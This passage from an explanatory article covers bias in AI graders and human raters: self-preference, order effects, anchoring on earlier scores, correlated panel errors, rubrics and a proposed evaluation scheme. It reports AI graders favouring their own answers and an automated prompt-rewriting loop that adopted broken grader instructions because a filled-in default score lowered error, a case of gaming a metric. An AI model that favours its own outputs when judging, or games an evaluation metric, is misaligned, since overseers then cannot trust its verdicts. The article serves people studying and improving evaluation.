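A developer can therefore measure a small bias in an AI grader in an afternoon, and in a group of raters within a week or two. But it can't fairly use the same evidence to pay individual raters for being unbiased. Suppose each rater judges 100 test pairs and earns a bonus for choosing the answer with the compliment between 45 and 55 times. About 73% of raters with no bias would get the bonus, but so would 52% of those whose true rate of choosing the compliment is 55%.

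### Hiding the author, earlier scores and consequences

The simplest precaution is to remove the author's name. Chae and colleagues found that falsely labelling work as the grader's own raised its score as much as a true label did, so the label can bias scores without giving the grader useful information.

Removing names from answers doesn't always stop a grader from recognising its own. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give reasons, then judge unlabelled pairs in which one answer was their own. When the grader's own answer was wrong and the other was right, recognising its own answer had a correlation of 0.63 with choosing it.

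They then had another model replace two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality, but graders became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. In these cases, the grader Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 27% to 34%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers included cases where the grader's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine graders and fell by up to 2.8% for the others.

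A more thorough disguise backfired. When the grader paraphrased the competing answer to put both answers in its own style, it chose its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, with no difference in style, the grader picks the answer whose content it agrees with, even if that answer is wrong.

No published study seems to have tested the effect of hiding authorship from the people who rate model outputs. Some raters may still recognise a model's style, but removing a name is so easy that a developer doesn't have to wait for evidence that it works.

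Earlier scores can influence a verdict too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests this in a grader that scores revised answers. One prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria, a second added that the answer was a revision, and a third also gave a randomly chosen earlier score. Comparing the last two prompts isolates the effect of the earlier score from the effect of knowing that the answer was revised. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise a grader's independence. All the invented scores were below the pass mark, so the test doesn't show what effect a high earlier score would have.

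A developer can also avoid telling the grader what will happen to the model. The consequences themselves may not have caused the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found, but a grader rarely needs this information, and omitting it does no harm. A developer shouldn't conceal from human raters that their work trains a model, but it can withhold which version they are judging and what score that version needs for release.

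### Random assignment, recusal and panels

Random assignment prevents raters from choosing which answers they judge, and stops a project manager from sending a favourite model's answers to lenient raters. It doesn't make anyone less biased. It is easy to do, but specialist answers still need specialists, so the developer has to randomise those among qualified raters.

The order of the answers should be random as well, and an AI grader should judge each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the Gemma grader changed its choice on 78.8% of pairs when the order changed. Random errors alone can't produce such a high rate. If a grader picks a given answer with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A grader that chose the first answer 88% of the time, whatever its content, would produce about the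 observed rate. Judging both orders doubles the number of judgments, but without it the developer might mistake a tendency to pick the first answer for favouritism.

Recusal means that a grader doesn't judge its own answers or those of its model family. Awuni and colleagues found graders favouring their own model family, which is direct evidence for this rule, and Mahbub and Feng recommend keeping a model from judging itself. Recusal may require the developer to give up its most accurate grader. The developer also has to find out which models were trained on the grader's text, because models from different companies can still be related.

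A panel of graders from several model families can reduce favouritism, because the graders tend to favour different families. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) combined the verdicts of five graders by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, although some remained. A model whose family is not on the panel can still be at a disadvantage against one whose family is.

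Panels do much less about mistakes that their members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine graders from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation between the graders' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

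independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

A panel of graders with this correlation would never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes, no matter how many a developer added. The nine-grader panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing one grader per model family didn't help, and some of the most closely correlated graders came from different companies. The result was similar on 1,000 comparisons between model answers, where the nine graders were worth two independent votes. The best single grader scored 95.5% on those comparisons and the panel scored 92.7%, but a developer without an answer key may not know which grader is best.

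Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the sentence tasks would be worth four to six independent ones. The estimate is rough because it treats the people who supplied the labels as interchangeable. It suggests that replacing some AI votes with human ones may help more than adding another AI grader.

### Rubrics and fixed checks

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of questions, such as whether an answer names the right dose. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than when graders chose between two answers, but about the same as when graders gave a single score. They measured it with the ratio

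how often a grader wrongly passes its own failures / how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, eleven of twelve graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were right. A ratio can be that high when both error rates are low. For example, a grader that wrongly passed 2% of its own failed answers and 0.1% of other models' failed answers would have a ratio of 20.

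Pombal and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored its own medical advice about 4 points higher than a panel of graders did. This self-preference was greater on rubric questions about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and it was also greater on questions that deducted points for a fault. Questions on which graders often disagreed tended to show more self-preference, so a developer could review those first. Deleting them all would be risky, because a rubric with only uncontroversial questions may leave out what matters most in an answer.

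Good rubrics take a long time to write. The medical test used 48,562 different questions for 5,000 conversations, and at five minutes per question, writing them would take about 4,000 hours. The evidence for rubrics comes from AI graders, and the nearest support for human raters is the finding that training people to judge photographs and tweets improved their work.

Where a program can check an answer, the program's result should override a grader's approval. Wahi (2026) recommends this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, after running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions. In an early version, a grader rated software from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human reviewers'. One rewrite was a meaningless placeholder. The grader stopped giving ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 every time. Because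 3 was close to the human average, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

An automatic check can therefore fail too. When a rating is missing, it should stop the process rather than fill in a made-up one. Wahi also plants cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. These recommendations come from one engineer's experience with small test sets, and no controlled experiment compares them with other arrangements.

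### A scheme for 50 raters and three AI graders

Suppose a developer is training a general assistant. The developer employs 50 raters, who each judge 400 comparisons a week at $30 an hour. It also uses three AI graders from different model families, none of which is related to the assistant or generated text for its training. Programs check code and arithmetic, raters judge difficult or sensitive answers, and the AI graders score the rest against rubrics.

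The developer pays raters by the hour, with no cap on time per comparison, and guarantees their pay for three months. Each week, every rater's work includes 20 golden questions and 20 matched pairs, all unmarked. Raters earn a small bonus for each golden question they answer correctly. The matched pairs don't affect pay, because the developer uses them to measure the group's biases. These tests take a tenth of the raters' time and cost $6,000 a week in wages.

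Before using an AI grader, the developer tests it on about 780 matched pairs for each feature it is suspected of favouring. During the project, three experts between them rejudge 250 randomly chosen AI verdicts a week, including those on which the graders were unanimous. At half an hour per verdict and $60 an hour, this costs $7,500 a week. After four weeks, the developer has 1,000 expert judgements, enough to estimate fairly precisely how often the experts agree with the graders.

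The experts change every three months, so raters have less chance to learn one person's taste. Raters can stay longer, because replacing them would waste their training. The AI graders stay the same during a training run, and the developer replaces at most one between runs.

Raters and AI graders see the prompt, the answers and the criteria, but not the author, earlier scores or one another's verdicts. Raters know that their work trains a model and includes hidden checks, but not which comparisons are checks. The experts don't see the verdicts they are checking. A separate team runs the tests and doesn't answer to the people building the assistant, who would benefit from good results.

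Some of these choices have direct evidence behind them, while others rest on studies of different work:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Remove authors' names | Direct for AI graders (Chae and colleagues); analogy for raters |
| Exclude related graders | Direct, from older models (Awuni and colleagues) |
| Use graders from several families | Direct for reducing self-preference (Pombal and colleagues), but shared errors remain (Kohli) |
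| Leave out consequences | Suggestive for AI graders (Gupta and colleagues); analogy with staff appraisal for raters |
| Let program checks override graders | One field report (Wahi) |
| Pay by the hour | Analogy with people searching for planets in telescope data |
| Pay for golden questions | A small direct experiment on identifying careful raters; analogy with proofreading for the effect of the bonus |
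| Guarantee raters' pay and rotate experts | Reasoning and analogy |
| Keep the testing team independent | Analogy with pollution auditors |

### After a failed check

A failed test may be a false alarm. If the developer tests three unbiased graders for five features each, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 tests will fail. The developer should therefore stop using the affected verdicts for training and repeat the test on new pairs. An unbiased grader would fail both tests in the same direction about once in 800 times.

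If an AI grader fails again, the developer removes it from the affected kind of comparison and has the other two rescore the answers. If the assistant has already trained on the biased scores, the developer may have to return to a version saved before that training, because correcting only later scores would leave in place what the assistant learned from them.

If the raters as a group favour answers that contain compliments, the developer can give some of them more time and see whether the bias shrinks. If it doesn't, the developer can clarify the criteria or remove the compliments before raters see the answers. Nobody loses pay, since the test can't identify which raters are responsible. A rater who repeatedly fails golden questions gets further training and a fresh set of questions. If that doesn't help, the developer stops sending the rater new work and pays out the guaranteed term.

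Before a replacement grader scores anything that affects training, it should score a fixed set of old answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 verdicts, gives three rules. If the new grader can no longer tell the answers apart, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks them differently, the developer has to rescore the earlier answers. The developer can correct the scores by adding or subtracting a constant only if they have all moved up or down by the same amount. Suppose the old grader gave three answers 5, 6 and 8. If the new one gives them 6, 7 and 9, subtracting 1 restores the old scale. If it gives them 7, 6 and 9, no constant will restore the order of the first two.
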